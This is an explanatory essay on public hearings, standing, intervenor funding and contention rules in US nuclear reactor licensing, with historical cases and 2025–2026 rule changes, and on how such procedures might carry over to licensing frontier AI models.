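# Public hearings and intervenors in reactor licensing, and whether AI licensing should have them

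## What a reactor licensing hearing is and why AI enters the question

A reactor licensing hearing is a formal proceeding held as part of deciding whether a company may build or run a nuclear reactor. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, holds these hearings. People who live near a proposed plant, and others it could harm, can ask to take part. Those the NRC admits become parties to the case and can challenge the application before a panel of judges, offer their own experts' evidence and appeal if they lose.

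In a contested hearing, an opponent who has been admitted to the case disputes part of the application, and the judges decide the dispute. A mandatory hearing takes place even when nobody objects, because the Atomic Energy Act requires one before a power reactor is built. It covers only whether the agency's review was sufficient to support the licence.

### What a reactor licence permits

It is illegal to build or operate a commercial reactor in the United States without the NRC's permission. The Atomic Energy Act requires the agency to find, before it lets a plant run, that operation will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court examined in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961).

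There are two main routes to that permission. The older one, which lawyers call Part 50 after its place in the federal regulations, has two steps. The company first applies for a construction permit by submitting a preliminary design and a description of the site. This permit only lets it build the plant. When the plant is nearly complete, the company submits the final design and applies for an operating licence, which lets it load fuel and start the reactor. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Burns, 2023) reports that every power reactor then operating in the country was licensed this way, except the newest project, Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

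Vogtle's new units used Part 52, which the NRC introduced in 1989 to make licensing more predictable. Under these rules, a single combined licence covers both construction and operation. A company can also settle parts of the case in advance. An early site permit approves a location before anyone has chosen a reactor, and a design certification approves a reactor design without a location. A later application can rely on either, and the NRC's reviewers do not go over the settled points again. The newer Part 53 rules also provide for combined licences.

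A combined licence prescribes inspections, tests and analyses of the plant, and the acceptance criteria for judging the results. Under the U.S. Code, the NRC must ensure that the inspections, tests and analyses take place, and must find that the plant meets the criteria before it operates.

The choice of route determines when objectors can request a hearing. Part 50 gives them two chances, but the second comes after the plant is built and the money is spent. Under Part 52, the main chance comes before construction, and the later one is narrow. For that later hearing, Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the NRC to publish a notice at least 180 days before fuel is first loaded. People whom the plant could affect then have 60 days to request a hearing on whether it meets the acceptance criteria. The request must contain enough evidence to show, on its face, that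 the plant has missed or will miss a criterion, and must specify what would go wrong in operation as a result. Even if the NRC grants the hearing, it can let the plant run in the meantime if it finds reasonable assurance of safety for that period.

### Who takes part

The **applicant** is the company that wants the licence, usually an electric utility or a reactor developer. It writes the application and, in any contested hearing, has the burden of proving that the application meets the NRC's standards.

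The **staff** are the NRC's engineers, scientists and lawyers. They examine every application whether or not anyone opposes it. Their two main documents are a safety evaluation report, which covers matters such as the plant's response to hypothetical accidents, and an environmental impact statement, which covers the plant's effects on its surroundings. During the review, the staff send the applicant written questions and hold public meetings. A separate group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviews each power reactor application and publishes its findings.

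The **licensing board** decides contested cases. The NRC draws its three judges from a standing pool, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel. The pool includes lawyers, nuclear physicists and engineers, environmentalists, chemists and economists, according to the preface to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances*, the agency's published volumes of decisions. In the first half of 2025 it had 19 members, nine of them full-time. A board rules on the particular points in dispute and does not redo the staff review.

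**The Commission** is the group of up to five members who head the NRC, not the whole agency. It makes the agency's rules, oversees the staff who review applications, and can review the decisions of the licensing board judges who hear complaints about those applications. The NRC calls its judges independent, but they work for the agency, so this can only mean that they are independent of the staff and the parties.

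An **intervenor** is a person, organisation or government that the NRC has admitted as a party, usually to oppose the licence or to change its terms. Anyone can speak at a public meeting or comment on a draft environmental impact statement, but a board must rule on an intervenor's objection and give reasons. To be admitted, an intervenor must show that the licence could harm its own interests, which is called standing, and raise at least one contention, a specific and supported objection to the application.

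To get a hearing, a group must have standing and raise at least one contention that meets the NRC's rules for admission. In January 2025, a board refused a hearing to two environmental groups, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, on Duke Energy's request to run its three Oconee reactors in South Carolina for another twenty years. Both groups had standing, but none of their three contentions met the rules. Intervenors who are admitted have no veto. If they prove a point, the board rules that the application falls short on that point, and the applicant can often repair it.

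### The statutory basis

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the NRC to grant a hearing at the request of "any person whose interest may be affected by the proceeding", and to admit that person as a party. This right applies to granting, suspending, revoking or amending a licence, and to transfers of control. The NRC must also hold a hearing on every application for a permit to build a commercial power reactor, even if nobody requests one. It may issue an operating licence without a hearing if it gives thirty days' public notice and nobody asks for one.

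Section 189a does not define an affected interest or describe a hearing in any detail, so the NRC has done both itself. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, once believed that the Act required formal, trial-like hearings in every case. According to the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a rule proposed in March, the prevailing view today is that informal hearings are enough for everything except uranium enrichment plants. The agency can therefore change much about its hearings without going back to Congress. It did so in 2004 and again on 3 November 2026, when it published the final version of the rule. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the final rule sets new deadlines and disclosure duties for cases noticed from 3 December but does not change the requirements for standing.

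Section 191 allows but does not require the Commission to set up three-member boards to conduct hearings and make decisions. Under the text in the U.S. Code, one member must have experience in running administrative proceedings, and the other two must have technical or other qualifications that suit the issues. The Commission may appoint members from private life or from its own staff. In its March proposal, the NRC said it was keeping boards in charge of contested cases because they are independent, combine legal and technical expertise, and can give hearings their full attention.

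### How the hearings came in

The 1954 Act opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC the job of regulating them. The AEC also developed nuclear weapons and encouraged private industry to expand the peaceful uses of atomic energy, as Mazuzan and Walker (1984) explain in *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation. The agency therefore had to judge whether reactors were safe enough to build while encouraging companies to build them.

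The conflict surfaced almost at once. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium of utilities that included Detroit Edison, applied to build the reactor later called Fermi 1 on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. It was to be a fast breeder, a relatively new type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The AEC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that they did not have enough information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC kept the report private and refused to give the state of Michigan a copy. It offered one to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, only on condition of confidentiality, and the Joint Committee declined. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told the Joint Committee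 that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, though the AEC had not yet ruled on the application.

In August 1956 the AEC voted three to one to issue a provisional construction permit without first holding a public hearing, which the law did not then require. Three labour unions, representing electrical, automobile and paper workers, petitioned to intervene at the end of the month, and the AEC let them in that October. A hearing examiner took evidence from January to August 1957 while construction went on. John Jennings, who led a local branch of the papermakers' union, told Congress he worried that once Detroit Edison had spent $40 million, the AEC might let the reactor run even if it proved unsafe.

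The unions' case was the first contested licensing proceeding under the 1954 Act, and they lost it. The AEC confirmed the permit in 1958 and again in 1959. A federal appeals court set that decision aside in 1960, holding that the agency needed to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation. In June 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court. It held that the AEC could allow construction on reasonable assurance about a reactor "of the general type proposed" and leave the definitive safety finding for the operating licence. The AEC had insisted that it was not committed to granting that licence, and the Court would not assume that the agency would abuse its powers in deciding.

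By then the dispute had already changed the law. In March 1957 Senator Clinton Anderson of the Joint Committee introduced a bill to give the expert advisers a basis in statute, publish their reports and require a public hearing on every reactor application. He wanted the AEC to "do its business out of doors". The AEC's general counsel thought hearings might sometimes be desirable but warned that a legal requirement would be hard to repeal once it was no longer useful. The AEC toned down its objections because the Joint Committee had combined the measure with something the agency wanted, government indemnity for nuclear accidents. The combined bill became law that September. The 1954 Act had already given affected people the right to request a hearing, and the 1957 law required one even if nobody requested it.

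The AEC interpreted the new law as requiring a hearing at the construction stage, another at the operating stage and more for significant amendments. Harold Green, a former AEC lawyer, later wrote that most of these were formalities in which only the applicant and the staff appeared. In August 1962 Congress passed a single act that limited the mandatory hearing to the construction permit and authorised the three-member boards. The AEC set up its first boards that year and the Panel in 1967. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split up the AEC, and the boards moved to the new NRC, which has no duty to promote nuclear power. The mandatory hearing survives, though Bowen and his co-authors, one of them a former NRC chairman, want Congress to abolish it. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a final rule from April, gives the agency more latitude in how it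 conducts the hearing.

### Legitimacy

Supporters of the 1957 law gave two reasons for public hearings, which concerned the quality of decisions and the public's response to them. The Joint Committee expected open discussion of a reactor's hazards to make reactors safer and to keep the public informed. A group of lawyers who met at the University of Michigan in 1956 recommended formal hearings to "help promote public understanding and acceptance of the atomic energy industry".

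A decision can be legitimate in two senses. In the first, people have good reason to accept it even when it goes against them, perhaps because the decision-maker was impartial, showed them the evidence, and heard and answered their objections. In the second, people do in fact accept it. A fair hearing may leave the losing side as angry as before, and a careless decision may meet no resistance because nobody knows what the agency overlooked. The Fermi permit was weak in the first sense from the day it was issued, because the AEC was withholding its own advisers' doubts, and it would have been just as weak if the unions had never objected. Reading a procedure and its case record can show whether people had good reason to accept a decision, but finding out whether they did accept it means asking them or watching what they do next.

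### Why AI enters the question

Some politicians, researchers and company executives have proposed that frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, should need a licence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability. Depending on the proposal, a company would need a licence to train a model above some threshold or to release one to the public, and a regulator could revoke the licence if the company broke its conditions. Training and release correspond loosely to building a reactor and running it. The reactor hearing is a candidate model for AI licensing because it deals with a similar difficulty. An accident could harm people outside the company, but the applicant and the regulator hold most of the technical knowledge,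 some of it confidential. Reactor hearings also have a record of some seventy years, including failures, that can be used to test claims about public participation. The fit is far from exact, because an AI model has users and bystanders everywhere rather than neighbours around a single site.

Whether any of the procedure is worth copying depends on how it has worked for reactors. That includes who gets in and who can afford to stay in, which objections a board will hear, what evidence an intervenor may see, and how long the process takes. It also includes whether intervention has made reactors safer or the public readier to accept them. If Congress created a licence for frontier AI developers, which parts of the reactor hearing would still make sense, and what would have to replace the rest?

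## Who may intervene and who can afford to

Anyone who wants to contest a reactor licence must first show standing. This is rarely the main obstacle for a new power reactor, because the NRC presumes that people who live near the site have standing. Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club both had standing in the Oconee case and lost on their contentions. Money is often harder to get. An intervenor needs experts and usually a lawyer, and Congress forbids the NRC to help pay for them.

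### The test for standing

To decide whose interests a licence may affect, the NRC borrows the test that federal courts use to decide who may sue.

The test has three parts: injury, causation and redress. A petitioner must show an actual or threatened injury that is concrete and personal. A possible radiation dose counts, as does damage to the petitioner's land. A general objection to nuclear power does not count, because any opponent could make it. The petitioner must also show that the licence under review would cause the injury or make it more likely. A neighbour cannot rely on existing ground contamination beside a plant to oppose a new reactor that would not add to it. Finally, a ruling in the petitioner's favour must be likely to prevent or reduce the injury, for example by refusing the licence or requiring the applicant to repair a defect.

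The NRC adds a condition, also taken from the courts, that the injury must be of a kind the relevant statute exists to prevent. The Atomic Energy Act protects public health, safety and security. The National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions, protects the environment. A customer who fears only a higher electricity bill does not meet the condition under either act.

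### The 50-mile presumption

Proving all this from scratch would be difficult. A woman who lives 20 miles from a proposed reactor would have to describe an accident, show that it could happen and trace the radioactive plume to her house before she could become a party to the case.

In cases about construction permits, operating licences and combined licences, the NRC presumes that people have standing if they live, work or otherwise regularly spend time within about 50 miles of the reactor. Licensing boards have applied the same presumption in cases about letting a plant run for another twenty years. The NRC reasons that a large release of radioactive material could reach that far, so everyone within that distance faces a realistic threat even if an accident is very unlikely. Petitioners do not have to estimate the probability of an accident. In 2009 the companies planning a third reactor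 at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland argued that the presumption was looser than the courts' own test for standing, but the Commission kept it.

How close a person must be to a reactor to have standing depends on the hazard. In a 1995 case about a small research reactor at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, the Commission accepted the standing of a person who regularly came within half a mile of it. For a minor change at an operating plant, a neighbour has to explain how the change could cause harm outside the site. Living nearby is often not enough to challenge a transfer of ownership.

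Roughly a third of Americans live within 50 miles of a power reactor, so the presumption covers most people with a local reason to object. It also applies across national borders. An Ontario group was among the petitioners who won a hearing on Fermi 3, which Detroit Edison proposed to build on the same stretch of Lake Erie as Fermi 1. The presumption does not help a specialist in a distant state, who may understand the reactor better than any of its neighbours.

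### Organisations

That specialist can usually intervene by working for an organisation. An organisation may have standing of its own, for example if it owns a nature reserve beside the site, but it more often represents a member. To represent a member, it must name at least one who would have standing alone, say where that person lives or works, and show that the person has authorised it to act. The case must also fit the organisation's purpose, and the member must not need to take part personally. A national group with its own lawyers and engineers can therefore intervene through one member who has a house 30 miles from the plant.

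### States, local governments and tribes

A state, local government or federally recognised tribe does not have to prove standing when the reactor is inside its boundaries. Otherwise, it must show how the licence could affect it. In either case, it needs an admissible contention to become a full party.

Governments also have a lesser role that private groups lack. If another intervenor has won a hearing, a state, local government or tribe can take part without a contention of its own. It can offer evidence on the disputed points, question witnesses where the rules allow cross-examination, and file its views with the board. The Atomic Energy Act specifically lets states do this without taking a side for or against the licence, which suits a state that has technical questions about a plant but does not want to oppose it.

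### Discretionary intervention

A board could still admit someone who failed the standing test. The Commission gave boards this discretion in 1976, in a case about the proposed Pebble Springs plant in Oregon. Under the rules the NRC adopted in 2004, a board could use it only if another petitioner already had standing and an admissible contention, so that a hearing would take place anyway. The board considered mainly whether the newcomer would help it build a sound record, but also the newcomer's interest in the outcome. It weighed these against the risk of delaying or widening the case, whether the existing parties already represented the newcomer's interest, and whether the newcomer could protect that interest elsewhere.

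In March 2026 the NRC proposed abolishing discretionary intervention. It argued that the Act does not require it to admit people without standing, that boards had hardly ever used their discretion, and that assessing the requests took time it could not spare under its new deadlines. It had found only two proceedings since 2004 in which a board granted such a request. One was the high-level waste repository case, where the board decided in 2009 that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, met the factors, but the Institute had standing anyway. The other was an enforcement case against Andrew Siemaszko, a former engineer at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The Commission overturned that board's decision in 2006 and remarked that the agency had not granted such a request in the previous dozen years.

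These figures show that boards almost never used this route, so it mattered little. It also cannot have delayed many licences, which weakens the NRC's argument about time, although the agency still had to answer the requests that failed.

The final rule of November 2026 probably abolished discretionary intervention, an exception for people who did not meet the requirements for standing. The National Law Review names two proposals that the NRC abandoned, and abolishing this exception is not one of them. The requirements for standing did not change, but the NRC could have abolished the exception without changing them.

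### NRC v. Texas

Party status in the NRC's case also determines who can challenge the licence in court. The Hobbs Act, which governs these challenges, lets a "party aggrieved" by an agency's order ask a federal appeals court to review it. In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *NRC v. Texas* who counts as a party.

The dispute concerned a licence the NRC had issued to Interim Storage Partners to store spent nuclear fuel in Andrews County, West Texas. Texas opposed the project and commented on the draft environmental impact statement, but it did not petition to intervene. Fasken Land and Minerals, a company with oil and gas interests in the region, did petition, and the NRC refused it a hearing. Fasken challenged the refusal in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and lost. Texas and Fasken also asked another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, to review the licence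 itself, and that court set the licence aside in 2023.

The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that only the applicant and those who successfully intervene are parties to a licensing case. Neither challenger qualified, since Texas had only sent comments and the NRC had refused to let Fasken intervene. The majority noted that Fasken had already contested that refusal in court. The Fifth Circuit had relied on an exception for agencies that act outside their powers, but the majority held that the exception was too narrow to cover this case. Because neither challenger was a party, the majority did not decide whether the NRC has the power to license private storage sites away from reactors.

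Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He would have treated Texas and Fasken as parties because they had taken part in the agency's proceeding. In his view, the licence for this private site was also unlawful, because federal law allows spent fuel to be stored only at reactors or on federal sites.

The disagreement matters because the NRC writes its own rules of admission. After the ruling, those rules largely determine who can challenge a licence in court as well as before a board. A court can still review a refusal to admit someone, but only to decide whether the NRC was right to refuse. A state government that wants to be able to sue therefore needs to file a petition by the deadline, because comments objecting to the licence will not preserve its right to do so.

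### Paying for a case

A group has to spend money before it knows whether it will get a hearing. It must support its contention with documents or expert opinion, and the NRC notes that petitioners already routinely file signed declarations from experts. If the board admits the contention, the group must also pay for testimony, replies to the other side's witnesses and perhaps an appeal. Many groups depend on lawyers and scientists who work for free or for reduced fees.

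Applicants complain about the cost too. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the process as "formalistic, lengthy and costly". But an applicant can treat a hearing as one cost of a project worth billions of dollars, and a utility with regulated prices can often recover the money from its customers. Some of those customers may belong to the intervening group, which has to rely on donations.

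In the United States, the NRC studied whether to fund participants in its cases in 1976 and decided against it. Congress later barred the agency from spending its appropriations on intervenors' expenses, and made the ban permanent in 1992. The Equal Access to Justice Act lets some private parties recover legal costs from the government when they win, but its provisions on agency hearings exclude cases about granting or renewing a licence.

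Occasionally an applicant pays an intervenor's expenses instead. In 1988 the owner of the Comanche Peak plant in Texas settled with the Citizens Association for Sound Energy, which had fought the plant's operating licence for most of a decade. The settlement was worth about $10 million, part of which covered the group's expenses. The group received the money only at the end of the dispute, and only because the owner had strong reasons to settle. Such a payment can also leave the public unsure whether the group withdrew because it had won its point or because the company had paid it.

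Matt Pociask, the NRC's general counsel, estimates that under the new timetable a hearing could begin within weeks of the board admitting a contention (The Vanguard USA, 2026). A shorter case should cost less in total, but a group will have less time to raise money and find an available expert.

The March proposal also included an early ruling on standing, separate from the ruling on contentions. It was supposed to save resources, but petitioners would save little. According to the timetable in Pillsbury (2026), a law firm's summary, a petitioner in one of the most complex cases would file its contentions on day 60 and could learn on day 67 that it had no standing. By then it would already have paid its experts. The early ruling would instead save the other side the cost of answering the contentions and save the board from having to rule on them.

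### Canada and California

Other regulators do pay intervenors, including the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which has run a participant funding programme since 2011. Members of the public, Indigenous groups and other organisations apply before a hearing, and a review committee recommends who should receive money. The money can cover expert advice, travel and preparing a submission, which recipients must then file. Total funding for a hearing has typically ranged from tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand Canadian dollars. Intervening is also easier in Canada, where a person may do so by showing an interest in the matter or by having expertise or information that could help the regulator.

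California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity and gas companies, compensates groups after they take part in its cases, provided that they would otherwise suffer significant financial hardship. A group gives notice early in the case that it intends to claim. Once the commission has ruled, the group must show that it made a substantial contribution to the decision, and it can then recover the cost of its advocates and experts at market rates. The utility pays, and recovers the money from its customers. Awards commonly run to tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The commission decides what customers pay towards the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, but it does not license reactors. A group can therefore claim the cost of arguing about the plant's finances before the commission, but not the cost of arguing about its safety before the NRC.

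Paying intervenors in advance helps groups with no savings, though some of the money will go to weak submissions. Paying them for results rewards useful work, but a group has to cover its own costs for a year or more and may never be repaid, which favours established organisations with full-time staff.

Opponents of intervenor funding object that it makes the public or the applicant pay for opposition to a lawful project, and that it encourages people to prolong a case. An agency that chooses whom to fund also gains some power over its critics. California reduces the first two problems by paying only for contributions that its commission adopted in whole or in part. The commission still has some power over its critics, however, because it judges whether a group contributed to its decision.

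### Groups without a lawyer

Many groups keep their costs down by sending a member to speak for them. The NRC's rules allow an authorised member or officer to represent an association or company, and the agency lets state and local governments appear the same way. Juanita Ellis, who led the group at Comanche Peak, was not a lawyer.

In March 2026 the NRC proposed to stop letting non-lawyers represent organisations and governments in its hearings. Individuals could still have represented themselves. The agency pointed out that federal law does not require it to admit non-lawyer representatives, and that federal courts do not let non-lawyers speak for anyone else. It also argued that its hearings demand legal skill, since they involve motions, rules of evidence and terms defined by earlier decisions, and that shorter deadlines would leave less room for mistakes. In many cases, it wrote, such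 representatives had misunderstood the procedure, filed documents the rules did not permit, or raised points a board could not consider.

The agency gave no figures for how often this happened or how much time it took. The proposal would also have been hardest on the groups that the funding ban already affects. A local association that could not afford a lawyer or recover the cost of one would have had to drop out or have its members petition individually. A board might then have faced several inexperienced petitioners instead of one.

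The NRC dropped the idea after public comments, so the final rule lets organisations continue to choose their own representatives. Ho Nieh, the agency's chairman, said that the rule "preserves public participation", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), which draws on the agency's announcement. His claim is fair with regard to the right to take part, but harder to defend with regard to the means, because the same rule speeds up the work and provides no money for it.

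### Standing in an AI case

Suppose Congress required a licence before a company could release a frontier AI model, and the regulator copied the NRC's test. A developer applies to release a new model, and three petitioners ask for a hearing. One lives beside the data centre where the company trained the model. Another followed dangerous medical advice from the company's previous model and spent a week in hospital. The third is an organisation whose members believe such a model could cause a catastrophe.

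The data centre's neighbour is the easiest petitioner to locate but has the weakest case. Noise and exhaust from the site's generators injure him personally, but the licence to release the model does not cause them. Refusing the licence would not help him, because the data centre would keep running for other work. His complaint belongs with the authority that issued the building or air-quality permit. He would have a stronger case if the licence covered training, which uses the site's power, but the company could still answer that it would train something else there. Either way, a statute about the dangers of AI models might not protect him against noise. Copying the 50-mile rule would therefore favour the petitioner whose complaint has least to do with those dangers.

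The injured user has a concrete injury, but it is in the past. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police officers had choked could not seek an order against the practice, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. The user would have to show that she expects to rely on the new model, or that her doctor or insurer does. On causation, the developer would argue that she was hurt by a different model, or that another company built the medical service that used it. She could reply that the new model has the same fault. Redress would then be straightforward, because the regulator could require the developer to correct the fault before release. She would probably have standing, but with a narrow objection about medical advice.

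The organisation fears by far the largest harm but would have the most trouble meeting the test, because a catastrophe would harm everyone, not only its members. A widely shared harm does not always rule out a suit. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court let a state sue over climate change, although the whole world shares the harm and the regulation at issue could only have reduced it slightly. However, the Court gave weight to the plaintiff being a state, and a private group could not count on the same treatment. A large membership would not help either, because in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) the Court refused to assume that a group with hundreds of thousands of members must include someone whom a policy would harm.

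The organisation would find it harder to show that the harm is likely enough. Courts ask whether a threatened injury is imminent or the risk of it substantial. The organisation wants the hearing to examine whether the model poses a substantial risk of catastrophe, so the board would have to settle much of the case to decide who could argue it. The NRC avoids this problem for reactors with its 50-mile presumption. It knows roughly how far a bad accident could spread, and it presumes that everyone within that distance has standing, without asking how likely the accident is. No such distance exists for an AI model. The developer could also argue that refusing the licence would achieve little if a competitor were about to release something similar.

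### Replacing distance

A regulator could keep the presumption of standing but base it on the developer's safety case, if developers had to submit one. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use. It would identify the harms that the developer had to control, and the regulator could presume standing for people exposed to them, such as patients of hospitals that plan to use the model or operators of computer networks that it could help to attack. The flaw is that the developer would determine who got the presumption, so people exposed to a danger it overlooked would not get it.

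The alternative to requiring standing is to admit petitioners for what they can contribute. Canada does this when it admits people with useful expertise, and the NRC did it, within narrow limits, through discretionary intervention. The NRC's version mattered little for reactors because nearly every serious opponent could establish standing through a member living within 50 miles of the plant. In AI licensing, it might be the main way to intervene. A researcher who has found a way around a model's safeguards may have suffered no injury, yet she can tell a board more than most of the people the model might harm. The objection is the burden on the board, which would have to explain each refusal and would have only its own judgement and the rules on contentions to limit the number of petitioners.

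Congress could choose such a test, because the Constitution's limits on the cases courts may hear do not apply to agencies. A researcher admitted for her expertise could therefore argue before the board but be unable to appeal, because she would have suffered no injury that a court recognises. *NRC v. Texas* requires a challenger under the Hobbs Act to have been a party to the agency's proceeding, but a party must still have standing in court.

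The NRC's rule giving governments automatic standing would also need changing. A rule based on the developer's location would give standing mostly to California, where several of the largest companies have their headquarters. It would make more sense to admit any state whose residents would use the model or be exposed to it, which would mean every state if the model were widely released. Foreign governments could seek admission on the same grounds.

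Money would matter at least as much in AI licensing as it does in reactor licensing. A group might need to hire people who can test a model, and pay for the computing power to do it, within a few weeks. The regulator could charge applicants a fee and use it to pay intervenors, either in advance or for results. It could also appoint a funded public advocate to argue for people who cannot organise themselves.

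### Rivals as intervenors

A frontier developer's competitors are among the organisations best able to find faults in its model. They have the staff and the computing power, and they would gain from a delay in licensing.

In the late 1990s Envirocare of Utah, a company that disposed of radioactive waste, tried to intervene in the NRC's licensing of its competitors. It complained that the NRC was holding them to easier standards. The NRC refused to let it intervene, because losing business to a competitor is not a harm that the Atomic Energy Act exists to prevent. In *Envirocare of Utah v. NRC* (1999) the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, even though that kind of loss can be enough for standing in court.

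Congress can let competitors intervene on economic grounds. For decades the Atomic Energy Act required an antitrust review of new reactors, and smaller utilities could intervene to argue that a large one would use its plant to shut them out of the market. Congress ended these reviews for new applications in 2005. In an AI statute, Congress would have to choose whether the regulator should protect competition as well as safety. If the statute covered only safety, a company could not intervene on the grounds that it would lose sales to a rival.

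A rival could still get in by other means. It could point to employees who use other companies' models and could be harmed by them. If the regulator admitted petitioners for their expertise, a rival would have more of it than almost anyone. It could also finance a public-interest group without revealing its role. Shutting rivals out completely would deprive the board of some of its best-informed witnesses, and a fault in a model is just as dangerous when a competitor finds it. A workable compromise would let a rival submit evidence without making it a party, so that it could not demand the developer's documents or appeal to delay the release. The board could also require every intervenor to disclose who is paying for its case.

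## Which objections are heard

A petitioner who has standing still needs at least one admissible contention, and the parties exchange documents, call witnesses and argue only about the contentions that the board admits. Someone with a general fear about a reactor therefore has to turn it into specific claims and find support for them, often before the staff have published their review.

### The six requirements

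The test is in the NRC's regulations, at 10 CFR 2.309(f)(1). For each contention, a petitioner must:

1. State the specific point of law or fact in dispute.
2. Explain briefly what the objection rests on.
3. Show that the point falls within the scope of this case.
4. Show that the point is material, meaning that it bears on a finding the NRC must make before it can issue the licence.
5. Give the facts or expert opinions that support the objection, with their sources.
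6. Show a genuine dispute with the applicant, either by identifying the part of the application that is wrong and explaining why, or by identifying something the law requires and the application lacks.

A contention must meet all of these requirements to be admitted. According to the NRC's headnotes to the 2025 Oconee decision, which are summaries printed above the opinion, a board may not supply support that a contention lacks. An expert's opinion is not enough if it states a conclusion without the reasoning.

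The petitioner does not have to prove the point at this stage. The Commission explained in 1989 that a petitioner need only indicate the facts or opinions it knows of at the time, "be it one fact or opinion or many". The quotation comes from *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards*, which the NRC wrote for its own commissioners in about 2013. According to the same document, a board that notices a serious problem nobody has raised must make an explicit finding and get the Commission's approval before taking the matter up.

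### Omission and adequacy

A contention of omission alleges that the application leaves out something the law requires, while a contention of adequacy alleges that it covers the matter but gets it wrong. For an omission, the petitioner mainly has to identify the requirement and the gap. The applicant can then fill the gap, which ends the contention even if the new material is poor. To challenge the new material, the petitioner must file another contention explaining what is wrong with it.

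Florida Power & Light planned to cool two proposed reactors at Turkey Point in Florida mainly with treated sewage water and to pump the leftover wastewater deep underground. In 2011 a licensing board admitted a contention from local residents and environmental groups that the company's environmental report had not analysed several chemicals, including toluene and heptachlor. These chemicals had been found in other Florida injection wells but were missing from the report's table of what the wastewater would contain. The deciding requirement was that there be a genuine dispute, and the petitioners met it by identifying a specific gap and giving a reason to think it was real. They did not yet have to show that the chemicals would harm anyone.

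The company added the chemicals to its report and concluded that their effect would be small. That ended the contention, so the petitioners filed a new one, arguing that the wastewater could rise into an aquifer that supplies drinking water. The board admitted the new contention in 2012, heard evidence in 2017 and ruled for the staff.

At Oconee, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club alleged that the staff's draft environmental impact statement did not adequately analyse the risk that the upstream Jocassee Dam would fail. The board rejected the contention. According to the headnotes, a report that the groups relied on was imprecise. The groups blamed a lack of access to information but did not explain what they were missing or why they could not get it. The board also applied an earlier ruling that a petitioner cannot just propose other inputs for a risk calculation, but must show that the existing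 analysis is deficient. The headnotes do not show which ground applied to which of the groups' three contentions, but all the grounds concern the requirements that a contention be supported and raise a genuine dispute.

The groups' complaint about access had some basis. In an earlier Oconee case, in 2022, petitioners pointed out that a significant portion of the relevant documents had passages removed. The board told them they still had to address whatever was public, which meant criticising an analysis precisely without being able to read all of it.

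### Objections to the rules themselves

A petitioner cannot use a contention to attack an NRC regulation. For example, applicants for most power reactors must show by calculation that the fuel cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, would not exceed 2,200°F if the reactor lost its cooling water. A petitioner can argue that the applicant miscalculated and the cladding would get hotter, but not that the limit itself is too high. To challenge the limit, it must petition the NRC to change the rule, or request a waiver by arguing that, because of special circumstances in the case, applying the rule would not serve its purpose.

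The restriction is sensible because, without it, opponents could make the same argument about a general rule in every case, and different boards could answer it differently. But it also gives intervenors less to contest as the NRC settles more questions by rule. When a company chooses a design that the NRC has already certified, nobody can reopen the design issues settled in the certification without a waiver, as the NRC noted in its March 2026 proposal. That leaves intervenors to contest mainly the site, the environment and the company's own plans for running the plant.

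### How the 1989 rule raised the bar

Before 1989 a petitioner only had to state a contention and its basis with "reasonable specificity". A board could not ask whether the petitioner had any evidence or really disagreed with the applicant. Those questions came up after the parties had begun the expensive work of exchanging documents. The NRC complained that petitioners could meet the standard by copying contentions from another reactor's case. Some intervenors had no witnesses and tried to build a case by cross-examining the other side's. In the licensing of the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina, intervenors proposed 500 contentions. The board admitted 60, and only about 10 were left to litigate after two years of negotiation.

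Pressure to change the standard grew after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Intervenors raised new issues based on the accident, and members of Congress worried that finished reactors would stand idle during long hearings. In 1981 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, set up a task force led by James Tourtellotte, an agency lawyer. It recommended requiring petitioners to supply facts or expert opinions and show a genuine dispute.

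B. Paul Cotter, the chief judge of the licensing boards, disagreed. He thought boards should instead have the same power as federal courts to dismiss claims that could not succeed. He also argued that most disputes about contentions arose because petitioners had to file them before the staff had finished their evaluations, so the boards had to rule on an incomplete record. He proposed that contentions be due no earlier than 60 days before the staff issued their safety report.

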